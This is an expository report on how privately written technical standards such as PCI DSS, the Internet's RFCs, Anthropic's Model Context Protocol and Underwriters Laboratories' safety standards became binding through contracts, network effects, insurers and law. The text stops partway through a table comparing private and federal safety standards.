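# How voluntary technical standards written by firms became binding industry norms

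## What a technical standard is and what makes one binding

Technical standards are written specifications or methods that many parties can follow and be checked against. Private organizations write most of them, and nearly all are voluntary at first. A few become rules that every firm in the field must follow.

When Cisero's, a family restaurant in Park City, Utah, opened in 2001, it accepted Visa's and MasterCard's terms because, it later argued in court, it could not survive without the cards most of its customers used. No legislature wrote those terms, and the card companies later held the restaurant to security rules that did not yet exist when it opened, the Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard (PCI DSS). In 2008 the card companies concluded that thieves had taken card data from the restaurant, and its card processor, Elavon, withdrew $10,000 from the restaurant's account toward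 the resulting fines, according to The Green Sheet's *Elavon versus Cisero's dispute could have major repercussions* (2012).

Cisero's denied that any theft had occurred on its premises, and much of the story comes from its side of a lawsuit. But PCI DSS was binding on the restaurant whether or not a theft occurred. The Green Sheet's *Cisero's amends counterclaim in Elavon case* (2012) explains that the restaurant's contract allowed fines if its payment system did not meet the standard.

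The PCI Security Standards Council owns and maintains that rule, and Visa enforces it. The council is a standards body, meaning an organization that writes and maintains standards under published procedures. In *What are the consequences to my business if I do not comply* (2012), it disclaims any role in running compliance programs or imposing penalties. Visa is a gatekeeper, meaning a party that controls access to something firms need and can make compliance a condition of access. A restaurant could ignore the council's standard if Visa did not require compliance, but Visa's *Account information security program and PCI* requires it of every business that stores, processes or transmits Visa cardholder data. When a merchant does not comply, Visa may charge the merchant's bank.

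### What counts as a standard

The White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB, 2016) gives US agencies a broad definition of a standard, which covers any rules, conditions, guidelines or characteristics for products or processes that are meant for common and repeated use. It includes test methods, data formats, definitions of terms and labeling requirements, but not professional standards of personal conduct or institutional codes of ethics. A standard may prescribe a design, such as a particular material and thickness, or it may state only the required result and leave the method open. OMB prefers the second kind where feasible.

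Cheit (1990), in *Setting Safety Standards*, cites a government estimate of 32,000 private standards in the United States in 1983. Most dealt with uniformity and interchangeability and were uncontroversial. Cheit estimates that the number with serious consequences for the public was "probably in the thousands."

Checking whether a product meets a standard is separate from writing the standard. Certification is a statement by a tester that a product or firm meets a standard. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) adds in *Conformity assessment* that the tester must be independent. ISO writes standards but certifies nothing itself. OMB lists certification as only one way to show conformity, alongside inspection, laboratory testing and a declaration by the supplier. A firm that declares its own product compliant has not had it certified, and the difference matters when money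 or safety depends on whether the product complies.

Definitions differ on whether a standard can be mandatory. The World Trade Organization's *Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade* uses "standard" for a document with which compliance is not mandatory and "technical regulation" for one with which it is. Under ISO/IEC Guide 2, the international guide from which the agreement takes most of its terms, a standard can be either, as the agreement notes. The agreement's distinction suits a treaty about import barriers, but it obscures the fact that a voluntary document can become mandatory without any change to its text. For this report, it seems better to use "standard" for the document and to ask separately what force it has.

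A patent, unlike a standard, is a legal right to stop others from using an invention. When a standard includes patented technology, anyone who must follow the standard must also deal with the patent's owner. OMB therefore considers such a standard a "voluntary consensus standard" only if the standards body has a policy that makes owners license the technology on non-discriminatory terms, either free or at a reasonable royalty.

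The line between a standard and a best-practice guide is blurry. Crocker (1993), in *Making Standards the IETF Way*, an account of how the Internet's engineers work, notes that they occasionally published advice on running networks without treating it as a formal standard. Roughly, a document is a standard if an outsider could check a firm against the text and determine whether it complies. Much advice fails that test, and many documents fall somewhere in between.

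A product that merely sells well may have no published specification, or only one that its owner controls. Hurwitz and Lu (2026), in *An Initial Assessment of Standards in Technology Tort Litigation*, use Sony's Betamax video cassette to show that whether a specification becomes a standard depends on adoption. Sony necessarily had a specification for Betamax, and it would have become "the standard" if the format had beaten VHS. Because Betamax lost, the specification remained one company's design. By contrast, Adobe published its PDF format in 1993 and submitted it to ISO in 2007, and it became an international standard the following year.

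### Five things that can happen to a firm that refuses

From here on, this report calls a standard binding when a firm that openly refuses it loses customers, connection, insurance, contracts or legal permission it cannot do without. The definition leaves out firms that pretend to comply, because their cheating shows that inspection is weak, not that the standard has no force. The firm must lose something it cannot do without because almost any refusal has some disadvantage, and a minor one, such as losing a discount, does not make a standard binding.

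Sometimes a firm that refuses a standard cannot connect to others, as with the Internet's technical documents, the Requests for Comments (RFCs). Equipment that ignores them fails to exchange data with everyone else's, though no one fines the manufacturer. Crocker observes that the developers of a specification have little leverage over those who adopt it, and therefore regards all successful specifications, by and large, as standards by popularity. The pressure to comply comes from other users and grows with their number.

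In other cases, a firm that does not meet the standard cannot get insured or approved. Cheit found that American gas utilities would generally not install or service an appliance without certification to the American Gas Association's standards. A stove maker could skip certification, but then almost nobody would hook up its stoves. The equivalent for electrical goods was a listing from the testing organization Underwriters Laboratories (UL). Cheit reports a common saying in the trade that an appliance without one could not be sold in the country.

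A standard can also bind a firm through a contract. According to Cheit, large retailers such as J. C. Penney wrote private safety standards into their purchase orders, so a supplier who ignored the standard was in breach with its biggest customer. The same mechanism bound Cisero's, a weaker party. Its lawyers called the agreement a contract of adhesion, a take-it-or-leave-it form written by the side with nearly all the bargaining power. People in the payments business were less sympathetic. In American Banker's *Industry Watches Cisero’s PCI Case And Its Possible ‘Explosive Solution’*, the consultant Edward Lawrence argued that merchants have to read their contracts and that protecting card data is a normal business expense. Both views can be right. The contract is ordinary law between two parties, and a merchant can decline to sign it, but the clause has force because declining means giving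 up cards.

A firm that departs from a standard may also break a law. This usually happens through incorporation by reference, in which a law or regulation makes a private document compulsory by citing it rather than repeating its text. The Office of the Federal Register, which publishes the US government's official journal of rules, says that material cited this way has "the force and effect of law" and that Congress allowed the practice to keep the volume of published rules down. Underwriters Laboratories, which writes standards, says its own are voluntary for manufacturers until a building, energy, electrical or fire code refers to them.

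Turning voluntary standards into binding rules is close to the default for federal agencies in the United States. A 1995 statute and an OMB circular require agencies to use private consensus standards instead of writing their own, unless that would be unlawful or impractical, and an agency that doesn't use them must report why. Many of these standards are copyrighted and sold, so a firm may have to pay to read a rule it must obey. OMB asks agencies to work with publishers on access, for example through free read-only copies, but does not require that access be free.

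Citing a standard in a regulation can also change its effect. Cheit describes how the Occupational Safety and Health Administration, the federal workplace regulator, adopted scores of private standards wholesale, on matters as small as toilet seats and stepladders, then damaged its reputation by enforcing them almost indiscriminately. Provisions that were harmless as a trade body's advice became absurd when inspectors could enforce them.

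The law can also give a standard legal effect without requiring firms to follow it. Hurwitz and Lu point to Article 40 of the European Union's AI Act, under which a system that meets officially recognized standards is presumed to meet the Act's requirements, as far as the standards cover them. A firm may take another route, but then it has to show that its system meets the requirements.

Finally, the firm may lose in court after someone is hurt. This is the weakest of the five, and people often overrate it. Hurwitz and Lu surveyed reported American cases on technology and injury and found that complying with a standard almost never wins the case for a defendant, while failing to comply is rarely enough by itself to lose it. Under New Mexico's model jury instruction *Ordinary care; evidence*, compliance with industry standards is evidence of ordinary care, but not conclusive.

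In *Ruffiner v. Material Service Corp*, the Illinois Supreme Court accepted that a standard without the force of law can be evidence of proper care, provided it is relevant. A towboat engineer who fell from a ladder had won $1.25 million, with the help of an expert who testified that the rungs were narrower than the 16 inches required by a national standard for fixed ladders. The court reversed the judgment and sent the case back because nobody had shown that the standard, which was meant for factories and power stations, applied to a boat. A compliant ladder would not have fitted in the 30-inch well where this one stood.

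Courts can also require more than the industry does. In *The T.J. Hooper*, the 1932 case where most discussions of the subject start, tugboats without radios missed a storm warning. Their owners had followed a common practice of the trade but still lost the case, because Judge Learned Hand reasoned that a whole industry may lag behind what prudence requires.

Still, fear of a lawsuit can lead firms to follow a standard even when court judgments do not. Hurwitz and Lu recount that surgeons took up X-rays within a few years of their discovery partly to protect themselves, once courts began to admit the images as evidence. Hurwitz and Lu's survey covers a fairly small set of reported decisions, so it cannot show how many firms complied to avoid a lawsuit. Where a legislature or regulator has already adopted a standard, courts treat it much more like a statute, and breaking it can be negligence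 in itself.

### Cases that strain the definition

If every firm in a trade follows a guide because its engineers like it, the guide is still not binding under the definition above, since a firm could drop it without losing anything it needs. PDF is a harder case. Hurwitz and Lu treat it as plainly voluntary, and it is for a person sending a document. But a company whose office software could not open PDF files would probably lose customers, and whether it could do without them depends on the company. A standard may therefore bind one firm but not another, and a guide that firms follow by choice can become binding, with no change to its text, when a large buyer starts asking for it.

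An industry-wide standard can bind firms differently depending on their size. Cheit discusses a familiar worry that the biggest firms can weaken a private standard by threatening to walk out. If they can, the standard constrains small firms but only describes what large ones already do. Cheit doubts that this applies to the many standards that outsiders such as utilities and building inspectors insist on, because a large firm that walked out would still have to meet them.

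A law that nobody enforces is still legally mandatory, but it is not binding in the sense used here if a firm can openly ignore it and keep its customers, insurance and permits. The law could still matter years later if an injured customer cites the violation in a negligence claim. Legal status and practical force are separate, so a voluntary guide can bind firms while an unenforced statute does not.

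### Who wrote the famous ones

The best-known cases fit poorly with the common account that industries wrote rules for themselves and those rules later became binding. Two of them, Moody's bond ratings and Visa's card security program, a forerunner of PCI DSS, each came from a single firm. William Henry Merrill, an electrical inspector at the 1893 world's fair in Chicago, founded Underwriters Laboratories with insurers' money. Researchers on US defense funding started the RFCs in 1969 and, Crocker notes, had no intention of building a global service.

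| Standard | Author | First users | What made it binding |
|---|---|---|---|
| RFCs | Researchers on public funds | The researchers themselves | Networks that ignored them could not exchange data with the rest |
| UL standards | An inspector's laboratory, with insurers' money | Insurers and electrical inspectors | Insurers and inspectors asked for approval; building codes later cited the standards |
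| Visa's program, later PCI DSS | One card company, later a joint council | Banks and merchants handling its cards | Contracts that came with card acceptance |
| Moody's ratings | One publishing firm | Bond investors | Financial regulations that relied on ratings |

Moody's differs from the other entries in the table because a rating is a method applied to a borrower, not a specification the borrower follows. It is included because its ratings gained force in much the same way. Who wrote a standard is a poor guide to how binding it became. Visa both wrote its standard and acted as its gatekeeper. Moody's could not make anyone use its ratings, but regulators later did. The RFCs never had a gatekeeper in the ordinary sense, and the pressure to follow them came from the growing number of other users.

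These four cases come from tens of thousands of private standards and are famous because they succeeded, which seriously limits what they can teach. The RFC series also contains much besides rules. Crocker describes early entries that ranged from detailed specifications to "whimsical fantasy," and later ones published only for information or experiment. Official backing doesn't guarantee adoption either, since standards with the force of law "can, and do, fail to gain popular use," in Crocker's words. The life cycle that Hurwitz and Lu describe, from loose custom to codified practice to legal baseline, is likewise based on railroads, cars and medicines, where the standards did end up in law. Failed standards may also have had expert authors, careful drafting and an early start, so only a comparison with rules that never found a gatekeeper can show whether those traits helped.

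## Binding by compatibility: the Internet's RFCs

A standard for exchanging data is worth nothing to the first firm that adopts it, because that firm has nobody to exchange data with. It becomes more valuable to each user as others join, which economists call a network effect. Protocols are sets of rules for how systems format and exchange data. *From TCP/IP to MCP* (Bucknall, Byrley and Hammond, 2026) compares the Internet's protocols with newer ones for AI agents and attributes the success of both to network effects and "soft power."

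### When refusing costs more than complying

Suppose 100 firms could adopt a new protocol. Each adopter pays $20,000 a year to comply and gains $1,000 a year for every other firm it can reach through the protocol.

| Other firms using the protocol | Yearly value of reaching them | Yearly cost of complying | Effect of refusing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $0 | $20,000 | Saves $20,000 |
| 10 | $10,000 | $20,000 | Saves $10,000 |
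| 20 | $20,000 | $20,000 | Breaks even |
| 60 | $60,000 | $20,000 | Loses $40,000 |
| 99 | $99,000 | $20,000 | Loses $79,000 |

Once more than 20 others have adopted the protocol, refusing it costs a firm more than complying, and the gap widens with each new user. A furniture maker might absorb a loss of $40,000, but an email provider has to follow the protocol because it has no business if it cannot reach anybody.

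The table doesn't show how a protocol reaches 20 users, since the first firm to join only loses money. Suppose 15 of the 100 are laboratories that run the protocol because a government pays them to, and ten other firms can comply for only $12,000. Those ten will join, because 15 contacts are worth $15,000 to them. That makes 25 users, so the other 75 firms now gain by joining. If the government had paid for only ten laboratories, a protocol with the same text would have stopped at ten users, because the ten firms with lower costs would have stayed out.

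The example also assumes that nobody can translate between protocols. If a firm could buy a translating device, called a gateway, for $5,000 a year, refusing would always be cheaper than complying, and the protocol would never bind anyone.

### From working notes to a standards process

The first users of the RFCs were much like the 15 laboratories. In 1968 the US Defense Department's Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA) set out to connect computers at four research sites in the western United States through a network called the ARPANET. The machines ran different operating systems and used different byte sizes. A few graduate students and staff members began meeting to work out what the computers should send one another.

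One of them was Steve Crocker of UCLA, the brother of the Crocker who described the Internet engineers' methods in 1993. In Flanagan's collection *Fifty Years of RFCs*, Steve Crocker writes that the group kept expecting someone senior to turn up and take over, but nobody did. In March 1969 they decided to write down their discussions, and Crocker lost sleep over whether the notes would seem to claim an authority the group did not have. He settled on the rule that "anyone could say anything and that nothing was official," and labeled the notes Requests for Comments.

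Braman (2016), in *Instability and internet design*, read the almost 750 RFCs of the first decade and found that in 1971 some authors worried that one user who departed from the agreed definition of a byte could threaten the stability of the whole network. The designers also wanted protocols to last at least a couple of years because they feared that nobody else would join otherwise.

The Defense Department made one important pair of RFCs mandatory on the ARPANET. Published in September 1981, they defined the Internet Protocol (IP), which addresses and routes packets of data, and the Transmission Control Protocol (TCP), which makes their delivery reliable. On January 1, 1983, the ARPANET's managers permanently disabled the older protocol, so every computer on the network had to use TCP/IP. The department could require this because it owned the network, but it had no such power over the universities,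 firms and foreign networks that adopted TCP/IP later.

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), the standards body that now develops most Internet protocols, first met in January 1986. Crocker put its attendance at 40 in 1987 and about 700 in 1993. Anyone may submit a working document, called an Internet-Draft. If a working group adopts the draft, its participants revise it in meetings and on a public mailing list. They do not vote, because the IETF has no members. The group's chair decides when there is "rough consensus," often after asking people to hum, and must make sure objections have been answered. A steering group then calls for comments from the whole IETF before it approves the text. *HTTP Cookies*, an account of one long IETF dispute, notes that an RFC never changes once it is published. Any correction requires a new RFC.

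The IETF's best-known slogan, "rough consensus and running code," comes from a 1992 talk by the computer scientist David Clark. In practice, the IETF requires running code mainly at the upper level of its standards track. According to Crocker, a specification could usually enter the track without any implementation, but to advance it needed at least two independent implementations that had worked together on every function. If two teams who share only the document can build programs that communicate, the document probably leaves out nothing important. The IETF has since reduced the stages from three to two and kept the test for the higher one, though many widely used protocols never go beyond the first.

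RFCs take a long time to produce. *Characterising the IETF Through the Lens of RFC Deployment* (McQuistin, Karan and colleagues, 2021) found that the median time from first draft to RFC rose from 469 days in 2001 to 1,170 in 2020.

Many RFCs are not standards. Flanagan's collection, itself an RFC, opens with a notice that it is not on the standards track, and an April Fools' Day RFC specifies how to carry Internet data by bird. But an RFC's official label is a poor guide to how binding it is in practice. The RFCs that described HTTP/1.0, the protocol of the early web, and HTTPS, its encrypted form, were only "informational." Bucknall and colleagues call both protocols standards, which is fair because the web ran on them.

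### What MUST means

RFCs that do set requirements use a fixed vocabulary, in which MUST marks an absolute requirement of the specification. McQuistin and colleagues counted MUST and similar keywords and found that the median number per page rose from 2001 to 2010, then leveled off. A firm may ignore a MUST, but it cannot then truthfully say its product implements the RFC.

Any further penalty depends on whether the computer at the other end reacts. QUIC, a protocol that web browsers use to carry data, requires a browser's first message to be at least 1,200 bytes long. A server that follows the RFC automatically discards anything smaller, so a browser that breaks the rule gets no connection.

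Browser makers could ignore the IETF's standard for cookies because doing so gave websites no reason to object. A cookie is a piece of text that a website stores in a visitor's browser. Netscape, then the leading browser maker, introduced cookies without going through the IETF. Under a 1997 RFC, browsers were to refuse, by default, cookies from third parties such as advertisers. Netscape and Microsoft left them on, and every website still worked. *The Role of Institutions in the Design of Communication Technologies* (2001) argues that the IETF could have caught the privacy flaws if cookies had gone through its process before they spread. Even if it had caught them, it could not have made the browser makers act on its findings.

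### Two protocols that began inside firms

Netscape also wrote the Secure Sockets Layer (SSL), which encrypts traffic between a browser and a website, mainly so that people could shop online. The IETF took SSL over, renamed it Transport Layer Security (TLS) and published it in 1999 as RFC 2246. The changes were modest, but they were enough to prevent the new version from communicating directly with the old one. The IETF replaced Netscape's own method for detecting altered messages with a published one, and required every implementation to support a common set of encryption methods that did not depend on the RSA algorithm, which was then patented in the United States. Tim Dierks, who co-edited the specification, later recalled that some of the changes were meant to keep the IETF from seeming to rubber-stamp Netscape's work.

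Netscape's competitors probably gained most. Microsoft had been promoting a rival protocol and could now build the same encryption as everyone else without depending on Netscape's decisions. Netscape gave up control of a design that survived almost intact, but it was losing the browser market anyway.

The published standard still did not bind most websites. According to Bucknall and colleagues, HTTPS was long used mainly for financial transactions, where card industry rules required it, and in 2017 half of the most popular websites still used unencrypted HTTP by default. Every browser could still load a site without TLS, so a site lost almost nothing by not adopting it. HTTPS became widespread only after Let's Encrypt made certificates cheaper and easier to get, browsers began to warn visitors about insecure sites, and the US government required encryption on federal websites.

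Other replacements for working protocols have also spread slowly. IPv6, the successor to the Internet's original addressing scheme, dates from 1998 and serves only about half of users. DNSSEC, which protects the directory of domain names from forgery, is still below 10 percent adoption after two decades. Network effects seem to favor whichever protocol is already in place, even if it is insecure.

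Google's QUIC changed far more in the IETF. It does the same job as TCP but has encryption built in, sets up connections faster, and stops one lost packet from delaying unrelated data. Google could deploy it in 2013 without anyone's agreement because it owned both a browser, Chrome, and some of the busiest websites. Google brought the design to the IETF in 2015, and the IETF published RFC 9000 in 2021. By then the working group had replaced Google's own encryption setup with TLS, separated the transport from web traffic so that other applications could use it, and encrypted more of each packet. The RFC's two editors worked for Fastly and Mozilla.

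Google had to move Chrome to a version of QUIC incompatible with its original one, but in return the rest of the industry began to run a protocol Google had designed. Other firms got a stable specification they could build from without having to keep up with Google's changes. Network operators could no longer measure delays by reading the parts of packets that QUIC hides. They got a single bit in some packets that lets them estimate delay, but its use is optional.

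### The rival that governments required

In the 1980s TCP/IP competed with Open Systems Interconnection (OSI), which had much stronger official backing. ISO developed OSI together with the international committee for telegraph and telephone standards, and the European Community, national telephone administrations, IBM and the computer maker DEC all supported it. From August 1990, US federal agencies had to require OSI in new network purchases. Yet by the early 1990s, many of the ISO committees working on OSI were coordinating by email that ran on TCP/IP. The mandates faded, and OSI practically ceased to exist as a working set of protocols.

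Bucknall and colleagues blame ISO's process, in which national delegations negotiated complete specifications before anyone had built them. The need to satisfy every interest made the result so complex that products from different makers had trouble working together. In Crocker's words, the IETF's participants, by contrast, "build what they specify and then use it." Timing probably mattered as much. TCP/IP already connected the universities and laboratories when OSI products reached the market, so an agency that bought OSI paid the full cost of complying but could reach very few others.

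TCP/IP's success over OSI was only partly a victory of a voluntary standard over a mandatory one. The Defense Department had paid for much of TCP/IP's development and had forced the 1983 switch on its own network. The OSI mandates governed what agencies bought, and an agency could buy OSI equipment and go on using TCP/IP. One part of OSI, the X.509 format for digital certificates, survived, and HTTPS depends on it.

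### Who writes RFCs now

People take part in the IETF as individuals, but most have employers. By the IETF's figures for 2025, 53.3% of participants came from business, 22.2% from academia, 9.2% from civil society and 8.3% from government. McQuistin and colleagues found that Cisco, a maker of network equipment, employed the largest share of RFC authors in every year from 2001 to 2020. In 2020 its share was about 12%, compared with 7.1% for Huawei and 3.8% for Google. The ten largest affiliations accounted for 35.4% of authors that year, up from 25.6% in 2001.

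Large companies carry more weight than they did, but no single company comes close to a majority. About 30% of each year's authors had never written an RFC before, and the academic share grew from 8.1% to 13.6%. *Two decades of IETF affiliations* (Zhang, McQuistin and colleagues, 2025) followed 73,764 people through 2023 and found that the diversity of organizations grew at first, then stayed flat or declined, including among RFC authors. Castro's slides on the same research called the concentration of participation "(very) roughly stable."

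Authorship is an imperfect measure of influence. An author still needs rough consensus, and objectors can block a text they had no part in writing. But a process that takes more than three years favors people whose employers pay them to stay with it.

### Anthropic's Model Context Protocol

The AI industry recently produced its own compatibility standard, which spread much faster than the Internet's. Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, released the Model Context Protocol (MCP) in November 2024. MCP gives AI applications a common way to connect to outside tools and data. Previously, each pairing of application and tool might need its own connector. Programs that make a tool available through MCP are called servers.

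OpenAI, Anthropic's largest startup rival, adopted the protocol four months later (SiliconANGLE, *OpenAI adds support for Anthropic's MCP LLM connectivity protocol*, 2025). By December 2025 Google's Gemini and Microsoft's Copilot supported it too. Bucknall and colleagues cite a count of over 70,000 potential MCP servers in February 2026, and note that the Internet took about two decades to connect a similar number of computers.

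Growth continued through 2026. *Two Years of MCP Builders* (Soria Parra and Delimarsky, 2026) reports more than 700 million downloads of MCP's development kits in the 30 days to November 23, up from about 90 million in the same month a year earlier. Automated systems download the same software repeatedly, so this figure is a poor measure of the number of users. Usage also rose, with ChatGPT users generating 98 times as many MCP tool calls in August 2026 as in January, according to the Agentic AI Foundation's *MCP Usage Surged as the Protocol Went Stateless* (2026).

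MCP is probably close to binding for a company that sells an AI assistant, since refusing it would cut the assistant off from tens of thousands of ready-made connections. The case is weaker for a tool's owner, because AI agents can often use a program's ordinary interface directly and can write a connector when one is missing. Agents can therefore serve as the kind of easy gateway that keeps a protocol from becoming binding.

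In December 2025 Anthropic gave MCP to the Agentic AI Foundation, a new fund it started with OpenAI and the payments company Block under the nonprofit Linux Foundation. Eight companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Microsoft, are top-tier members, and each appoints a member of the governing board. The Gates Foundation, the fund's first philanthropic member, also took a board seat in September 2026, according to the Linux Foundation's *Agentic AI Foundation Welcomes the Gates Foundation*.

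The transfer changed less about technical control than it might seem. Anthropic's *Donating the Model Context Protocol and establishing the Agentic AI Foundation* promised that the protocol's governance model would "remain unchanged." Under its rules, two Lead Maintainers can veto any decision, and only they can propose changes to the rules, which need approval from two-thirds of a wider group of core maintainers. The IETF has no position with comparable power. No company has a reserved seat, and the core maintainers include engineers from Amazon and Microsoft. But one Lead Maintainer, David Soria Parra, created the protocol at Anthropic with a colleague, and the other, Den Delimarsky, worked at Anthropic when he took the post in April 2026, according to the Model Context Protocol Blog (2026).

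The protocol's popularity has also begun to constrain its maintainers. In July 2026 they published its largest revision so far and promised at least 12 months' notice before removing any feature, according to McCaffrey (2026) in *MCP Graduates to Enterprise Infrastructure*. The same pressure limits security fixes. In one study that Bucknall and colleagues cite, 96.6% of the tested servers that used MCP's original method for registering applications had a flaw in it. The maintainers moved to another method in November 2025 but kept the old one as a fallback so that existing software would keep working.

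In April 2026 the firm OX Security disclosed a different weakness. When MCP's official software starts a tool on a user's machine, it passes the command to the operating system without checking it. Anthropic replied that this was not a flaw in MCP, because the design assumes a trustworthy configuration, and that application developers were responsible for safeguards. One proposed fix would have let applications launch only verified servers, but it would have broken every existing server that starts this way.

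## Binding through insurers and inspectors: Underwriters Laboratories

Network effects give a lamp maker no reason to follow a safety standard, because a lamp with badly insulated wire lights a room as well as a safe one. In the United States, the pressure to follow safety standards for electrical goods came first from fire insurers, which had to pay when buildings burned.

### A laboratory above a fire station

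In 1892 fire insurers considered refusing to cover the world's fair in Chicago. They worried most about the Palace of Electricity, where builders had run untried wiring close to a facade of cheap jute and plaster, according to Underwriters Laboratories' authorized history, *Engineering Progress* (2016). Two insurers' associations brought in William Merrill, who inspected wiring for Boston's fire insurers. Merrill had already urged the Boston insurers to test electrical equipment before it went on sale, but they had refused. His inspections in Chicago helped persuade the insurers to cover the fair.

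After the fair, Merrill founded the Underwriters' Electrical Bureau. Underwriters are insurers who decide which risks to accept. Insurers and some equipment manufacturers funded the bureau, and its laboratory was a room above a fire patrol station. The bureau's first report, dated March 24, 1894, covered an asbestos paper that its maker sold as fireproof and nonabsorbent. Merrill found that the paper would not burn but did absorb water, so it was unsuitable as electrical insulation. In 1895 he and a small staff ran 75 tests on a budget of $3,000.

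The National Board of Fire Underwriters, the insurers' national association, soon began contributing, and through it Merrill could reach hundreds of insurance companies. In 1901 Illinois chartered the laboratory as Underwriters Laboratories, Inc. (UL). The charter let it test appliances and make contracts with their manufacturers about "the recommendation thereof to insurance organizations." UL had no other formal power, and insurers could ignore its engineers' findings.

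### One electrical code instead of five

A well-made switch can still start a fire if an electrician installs it badly. According to Earley's *125 and Counting* (2021), five incompatible sets of installation rules were in use by 1896. In March of that year, 23 people met in New York to work toward a single code. They came from insurers, electric light companies, General Electric, Westinghouse, the telephone and telegraph companies, and societies of architects and engineers. Merrill represented the National Board.

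The minutes of the National Conference on Standard Electrical Rules show that insurers' rules already had some force by then. C. H. Wilmerding, president of the electric light companies' association, complained that power companies were often advised to throw out large stocks of material that no longer passed. William McDevitt, who spoke from the insurers' side, referred to the insurers' rules as laws when he said the light companies had a right to take part in "what laws we are framing." The companies complained that they had lost that right. A joint bureau had drawn up national rules in 1890 and 1891, but its president never reconvened it, and the electrical companies had no say in later changes.

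This time the organizers borrowed from German and English rules as well as the five American codes, and sent a draft to 1,200 people in the United States and Europe before finishing the text in 1897. The National Board of Fire Underwriters' *National Electrical Code* listed nine associations whose delegates had voted unanimously to recommend it.

Much of the code was exact, requiring, for example, that outdoor wires hang at least a foot apart and seven feet above a flat roof. But it left many decisions to "the Inspection Department having jurisdiction," which could allow exceptions in writing and decide what counted as an approved case for a motor. Anyone unsure whether a device met the requirements could consult test results at inspection offices, and Merrill's laboratory supplied copies of its reports. Earley notes that most inspectors then worked for insurers and that government inspectors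 were rare, so largely the same people enforced the code and paid for the laboratory.

### How the label spread

An insurer could refuse to cover a building that contained a particular switch, though it could not ban the switch itself. The Factory Mutual Fire Insurance Companies, which insured mills and were not among UL's sponsors, told their members in 1899 that "only approved fittings should be used." They revised their approved lists every quarter and, on request, gave special approval to reliable devices that were not yet listed. They also advised members to require in every electrical contract that work strictly conform to the National Electrical Code. A mill owner who did so extended the insurer's rule to the electrician, who then had a reason to buy only fittings that would pass.

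Underwriters Laboratories (UL) published its first list of approved fittings in 1898 and wrote its first standard, for tin-clad fire doors, in 1903, according to Wernick's *Underwriters Laboratories, Inc.* With a written standard, a manufacturer could check a design before paying for a test.

A list had one serious weakness. UL had tested a sample, and nothing stopped the manufacturer from making a cheaper version afterward. The label service, which Merrill began in 1906, dealt with this by following the product into the factory. (Wernick dates labels on fire extinguishers, and the first factory inspections, to 1905.) It worked in five steps:

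1. The manufacturer applied, described the device and sent samples.
2. UL's engineers tested the samples under harsh conditions, often until they failed.
3. A council of outside experts, many of them insurance underwriters, reviewed the findings and could reject them.
4. A local inspector checked the first lot of goods against a handbook written for that product, then kept visiting the factory.
5. UL tested the product again at least once a year.

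In 1916 a test took a month on average, and about half the products failed. But a manufacturer could often fix the fault with minor changes and pay for another test. The number of labels rose from fifty million a year in 1915 to fifty million a month in 1923.

The label also let inspectors and shopkeepers who had never read a test report decide on the spot whether to accept a fixture by looking at its back.

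City governments then made the same private documents legally binding by incorporating them into law by reference. By 1990, according to Cheit, the National Electrical Code was law in most of the country. Thousands of local governments had also adopted model building codes that cite standards by UL and other private bodies. Those bodies kept the copyright in texts that had become law. Under such a code, an electrician who installed the wrong equipment risked failing the city's inspection as well as the insurer's.

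Retailers such as J. C. Penney used purchase orders to extend the requirement to toasters and hair dryers, which customers plug in themselves and inspectors usually don't see.

Insurers, inspectors and stores, not UL, controlled access to the market, and each found it cheaper to ask for UL's label than to test products itself.

### Federal law and a rival laboratory

Congress created the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) in 1970, and the agency's early rules on workplace equipment named UL. Some accepted approval by any "nationally recognized testing laboratory," with UL and Factory Mutual as examples. Others accepted only those two, so an employer who bought anything else broke federal law. Hoists on certain scaffolds, for example, had to meet the requirements of UL or Factory Mutual, and a truck carrying explosives could use only fire extinguishers that one of the two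 had listed.

In 1973 OSHA published a procedure for qualifying other laboratories but never put it into effect. MET, a small laboratory in Baltimore, first applied in 1974 and waited 15 years. The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces competition law, complained to OSHA twice in the 1970s. The second time, OSHA's head promised a solution within months, but nothing changed until MET sued in 1982. Compliance Engineering's *Lenny and Goliath* (1995) follows the dispute in detail, with obvious sympathy for MET's founder, Leonard Frier.

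OSHA settled the case in 1983 and agreed to remove both names from its rules by March 1984. In an analysis that January, it admitted that it had in effect created an "equipment testing duopoly," which might be a monopoly for some equipment. It missed the deadline, and MET sued again in 1987. A federal judge gave OSHA 120 days to finish.

The final rule appeared in the Federal Register on April 12, 1988. It took the two names out of 23 provisions and let any laboratory apply for recognition. An applicant had to show that it:

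- had the equipment, staff and written procedures to test the products in question
- inspected factories and checked how manufacturers used its label
- was completely independent of the products' makers, sellers and users
- produced unbiased reports and handled complaints fairly

UL did not oppose the change. "We don't want to be singled out," its representative said at OSHA's hearing. But the rule also gave UL and Factory Mutual automatic recognition for five years, which OSHA then extended indefinitely. OSHA recognized MET in May 1989, but MET and other laboratories needed approval for each test standard and each site, while UL could add either without approval. MET sued a third time in 1994, and UL joined the case to argue that OSHA had no authority to correct unfair competition.

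During that case an OSHA auditor reported that several UL programs, which let manufacturers do some of the testing, appeared to go beyond what OSHA's rules allowed. The court ordered OSHA to finish reviewing UL. In March 1995 OSHA issued an interpretation that allowed laboratories to accept manufacturers' test data under certain conditions, as long as the laboratory itself decided whether the product passed. OSHA recognized UL that June. Compliance Engineering presents this as OSHA changing the rules because UL could not meet them, which seems fair, although nobody had shown that the programs endangered anyone.

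More than ten laboratories had recognition by then, and Compliance Engineering reported lower prices and shorter waits. UL still held at least 80 percent of the market for certifying electrical appliances and well over 90 percent for components, partly because of its long head start and partly because it wrote most of the tests. OSHA found in 1988 that most of the standards laboratories used on workplace equipment were national standards that UL had developed. The 1988 program opened certification to competition but hardly changed who wrote the standards, so a rival certifying a switch usually still tested it against UL's standard.

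OSHA's formal position is that recognizing UL as a testing laboratory "is not a delegation or grant of government authority" (*Underwriters Laboratories Inc., Renewal and Expansion of Recognition*, 2002). That is legally correct, since OSHA decides which equipment needs certification and which laboratories may certify it. But for a manufacturer whose product fails, the practical effect may be the same as if UL had that authority.

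### How private and public safety standards compare

UL's success does not show that its standards were good. Cheit looked for hazards for which both a private body and a federal agency had written safety standards, and found four suitable for comparison.

| Hazard | Private standard | Federal standard |
|---|---|---|
| Dust explosions in grain elevators | National Fire Protection Association | OSHA |
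| Woodstoves | UL | Consumer Product Safety Commission |
| Unvented gas space heaters | A committee under the American Gas Association Laboratories | Consumer Product Safety Commission |
| Fire extinguishers and smoke detectors in aviation | National Fire Protection Association | Federal Aviation Administration |

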